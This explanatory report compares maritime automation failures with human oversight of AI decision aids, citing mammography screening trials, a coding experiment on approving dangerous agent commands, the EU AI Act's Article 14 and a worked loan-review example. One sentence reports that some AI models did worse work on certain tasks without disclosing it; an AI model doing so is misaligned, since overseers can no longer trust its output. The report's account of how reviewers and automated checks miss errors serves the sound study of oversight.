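Checking CORA's sources was useful on average, since its answers were right on 92.9% of questions when most raters found a supporting source and on 65.8% when they did not. Source checking was therefore a better check than Royal Majesty's hourly plots. But CORA chose the sources itself, so a poor search could produce both a wrong answer and a document that seemed to support it. A physician who read only those documents could not see what the search had missed.

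There were few wrong answers, and the comparison was not randomised. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more willing to say a source supported it. Randomly adding misleading citations to some answers would give a better estimate of their effect.

Explanations can have the same weakness as citations. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

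Even a person working separately from the machine may miss the same cases. In the coding experiment, the testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed, compared with 137 (15%) of the 937 that it blocked. The commands that were hard for the check to recognise were probably hard for people too. Adding the testers' refusals to the check's blocks would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

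In a UK breast screening study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the first human readers made their decisions without seeing the AI system's opinion. If they decided not to recall a woman for more tests but the system flagged her case, a panel of senior readers reviewed it with the suspicious regions marked. This takes extra time, but the system's mistakes cannot influence the first readers.

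This pattern also applies to AI decision aids, but the size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on the task and on what else the reviewer can consult.

### Attention that fades

The testers in the coding experiment refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more permission requests. The automated check's performance stayed the same.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The cause may also differ from that on a ship at night, because the testers had too many interruptions rather than too little to do.

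The German screening data suggest another way that attention may weaken. The AI system tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. Radiologists who could see these tags spent a median of 16 seconds on such examinations, about half as long as on unclassified ones. Saving time on low-risk cases is the purpose of the tag, but the radiologists may also have found fewer of the cancers that the system missed:

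with AI support: 20 cancers ÷ 154,891 examinations tagged normal ≈ 1.3 per 10,000

without AI support: 25 cancers ÷ 107,164 examinations tagged normal ≈ 2.3 per 10,000

In the second group, the system produced the tags but did not show them to the radiologists. If the first group had found cancers at the second group's rate, it would have found about 36 instead of 20. The difference could reflect less careful reading, but the numbers are small, and radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI. The 16 cancers possibly missed are also far fewer than the 204 diagnosed after alerts.

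These results partly support the maritime pattern. People may pay less attention after many approvals or when a system has already labelled a case as safe. But none of these participants had to watch an AI system that almost never needed intervention, which would be the closest equivalent to a quiet watch.

### Takeover by people out of practice

Many people worry that AI will erode professional skills. In emergency medicine, warnings about this come partly from opinion articles and surveys, according to *Large language models in emergency medicine education*. These sources show what people expect but don't measure how much skill anyone has lost.

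The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that provides indirect evidence. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
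|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI system's suggestions were right, the three groups performed almost equally well. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy might therefore not notice, until the system made a mistake, that its less experienced radiologists depended on it. If AI assistance kept new radiologists from gaining experience, the hospital could fail to notice for years.

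But this experiment compared people with different amounts of experience and did not measure skill loss. A direct test would first measure how well people work alone, then give half of them AI assistance for several months, and then test everyone without it. It should also include a sudden failure in the middle of a task.

None of the trials described here removed the AI system after long use, so they did not test whether the takeover problem also occurs with AI decision aids.

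### Why AI support worked in Swedish breast screening

People can also supervise AI successfully. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to screening with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read each examination without AI. In both groups, radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

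These detection rates count cancers found at screening as a share of all those found at screening or in the following two years. The counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026):

with AI: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%

without AI: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

The radiologists also had less work with AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 61,248 readings with AI and 109,692 without it, a reduction of 44%.

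The benefit to patients is less certain. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years, and that reduction could be due to chance. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have appeared before the next screening. Finding them early may still help, but these results do not show that fewer women will die.

#### How the radiologists used the AI system

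*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) describes a cancer screening procedure that avoided several problems found on ships. The AI system scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which concentrated human attention on the tenth of examinations most likely to show cancer.

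The radiologists first looked at the images without the system's marks on suspicious areas, then with the marks, which were available for only about 30% of examinations. They could see the risk score from the beginning, so their first reading was not fully independent. The second radiologist could also see the first one's assessment.

For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, radiologists were instructed to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They therefore needed a reason to dismiss a serious warning, whereas a ship's officer can often dismiss one by pressing a button.

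The radiologists were also well practised. Only those with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read examinations alone, and 12 of the 16 read at least 5,000 a year. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide whether to read with or without AI. This assigned the work randomly, but it also gave the radiologists regular practice without AI. The trial therefore cannot show how they would perform after years of reading only with AI.

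In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, trial leader Kristina Lång explains that enough time had passed to assess the cancers that screening missed. Hospitals can use that assessment to judge both the AI system and the people using it, but it comes too late to help a radiologist during a session.

The Swedish trial tested all these features together, so it does not show which ones mattered. The AI system's accuracy may explain much of the improvement. The trial also used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with mostly experienced radiologists. In the German study, detection was 17.6% higher with AI. This supports having radiologists read first, but the study did not compare that order with showing the AI result first.

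### Does a reviewer improve on AI alone?

The Swedish trial had no group in which AI worked alone. In three randomised trials that had one, summarised by *AI Consilium*, doctors working with AI did not reliably outperform AI alone. An essay in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026 argued that where AI consistently does better than people, it also does better than people and AI together, according to Medical Economics. Reviewers can make results worse if they reject more good recommendations than bad ones.

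The German researchers calculated that if radiologists had not read any of the examinations the AI system tagged as normal, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% when they read them all. Reading those examinations, which made up more than half of the total, added little to the detection rate, though it matters to the women whose cancers the radiologists found in them.

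This is a good argument against reviewing everything the same way, but a weaker one against human review in general, because a system with good average results may still fail on unusual cases. Anthropic replaced most approvals with an automated check but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Reviewers are more likely to examine those changes properly if they do not also have to approve hundreds of routine commands.

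### How AI decision aids differ from navigation equipment

A crew eventually learns that its ship has run aground, but a bad recommendation from an AI decision aid may never be discovered. If a bank wrongly refuses a loan, it does not learn whether the applicant would have repaid it. The reviewer then gets no feedback, and a low number of known errors may only mean that other errors have not been found.

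An AI aid built on a language model can also give a fluent, persuasive explanation for a wrong answer, whereas an electronic chart with the wrong depth setting only draws a line in the wrong place. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that such explanations make people more likely to accept bad advice, but reports that the studies it identified had not tested this directly.

Navigation equipment performs a limited set of functions that engineers can test, such as whether an alarm sounds when a ship approaches a depth contour. A general-purpose AI model may be used to summarise medical records, write code and assess contracts. Good results on one task are weak evidence about another, and users may not know which tasks anyone has tested.

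The system may also change after the user has learned its weaknesses. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a newer version of a mammography system gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. The two versions performed almost equally on cancers that appeared between screenings. The Swedish trial used the older version, so its results may not apply exactly to the newer one. Ships' equipment also changes, but some AI products change several times a year.

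Some AI models have also done worse work on certain tasks without disclosing it, which a chart display cannot choose to do.

Other differences make AI decision aids easier to supervise. A loan officer can put a difficult application aside until the next day, while the officer of a moving ship may have seconds to act. An organisation can also give the same case to several reviewers, or insert cases with known answers, to measure how many errors people catch. Such tests would be much harder to run safely with real ships near shoals.

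### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design systems it classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, as the industry federation Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes.

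The text, published in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, as far as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

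The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and how people use it. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

The EU postponed these requirements in July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) to AI systems in products covered by Annex I.

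Article 14 addresses several of the maritime failures, including poor understanding of the equipment and difficulty taking control. But it mainly concerns what overseers are able to do, not how often they do it. The doctors in Pakistan had learned about AI's limits and were free to ignore its advice, yet wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. The article also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

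*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses how to check that oversight works. Checking for an override button and training records would be easy, but could repeat the mistake of the ship audits that found nothing wrong. Giving reviewers cases with known errors would test oversight more directly.

### Reviewing a loan recommendation

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to read loan applications and recommend whether to approve them. A loan officer must confirm each decision. One applicant has two jobs that each pay €1,500 a month, but the system misses one of the payslips. It recommends refusal because repayments of €675 a month would take 45% of the applicant's income, and the bank's limit is 35%. The correct share is:

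€675 ÷ €3,000 = 22.5%

Before the system handles any real application, the bank should do the equivalent of checking a ship's route by testing the system on old applications, including some from people with several jobs. It should also check whether the 35% limit is suitable. If it isn't, a bank officer who carefully applies it will confirm bad decisions, just as Ovit's officers followed an unsafe route. The bank should repeat the tests after each update.

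People can also start to ignore alarms that go off too often. A bank's system could alert the officer when an applicant lists two employers but the system has read only one payslip. The officer can investigate each alert if they appear on 2% of applications, but will probably start to dismiss them if they appear on half because many people list former employers. The bank would then do better to fix the form than to tell officers to pay more attention.

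The officer also has to verify the system's information about the applicant. The written reason for refusal agrees with the income figure on the screen, but both come from the same mistake. The officer should open the payslips and calculate the income before seeing the recommendation. If this takes 12 minutes per application, an officer with six hours a day for reviews can fully check 30. With 120 arriving each day, the other 90 will get little or no examination.

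The bank could choose 20 of the 30 applications because they are close to the limit or have caused an alert, and pick the other ten at random. The random checks can reveal unexpected errors. After 20 working days, the officer will have checked 200 random applications. If ten contain a serious error, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 9%. The bank should record that nobody fully reviewed the remaining applications, instead of treating a click as a review.

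To check whether the officer stays attentive, the bank can add test applications with known errors to those that get only a quick look. Suppose the officer catches 12 of 20 test errors in a month. The bank also has 1,800 real applications that get a quick look each month, and at a 5% error rate, 90 of them contain an error. If the officer catches the same 60% of these, the officer will miss 36. The bank can also use the tests to see whether the officer catches fewer errors late in the day and needs shorter sessions.

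Finally, the officer must be able to take control. The officer should be able to reverse the refusal without a long approval process, and the system should not send it if the officer does nothing. The bank also needs a plan for working without the system. Fully checking 120 applications a day would take 24 hours of work, or four officers spending six hours each. Staff who regularly decide some cases without AI would be better prepared for this.

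If the AI system fails or the reviewer does not respond, a loan decision can usually wait a day. In a hospital that uses AI to decide which patients to see first, waiting could be dangerous, so a nurse should assess the patient immediately.

Some errors will still get through, so the bank can tell refused applicants what income figure it used and give them an easy way to correct it. The applicant in this example knows about the second job and can notice that half of the income is missing without understanding the AI system.

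### Comparing the five patterns

| Pattern | Maritime evidence | AI evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval without examination | Muros's master usually signed voyage plans after sailing | 86% of 1,053 testers approved a dangerous command | Carries over, especially to frequent small approvals |
| Warnings ignored because most are false | Many officers silenced alarms or accepted them without investigating | Coding users often bypass permission requests, but German radiologists accepted 48% of alerts although only 9% led to a cancer diagnosis | Carries over in part |
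| Checks that share the system's error | Royal Majesty's hourly plots used the faulty GPS position | Physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support CORA's wrong one | Carries over, but the size of the effect is uncertain |
| Attention that fades | Officers fell asleep or stopped following the ship's progress | Testers refused 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests | Carries over in part; quiet monitoring is untested here |
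| Takeover by people out of practice | Aratere's crew had not practised taking control of the new steering system | Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better, but the experiment did not measure skill loss | Untested by these trials |
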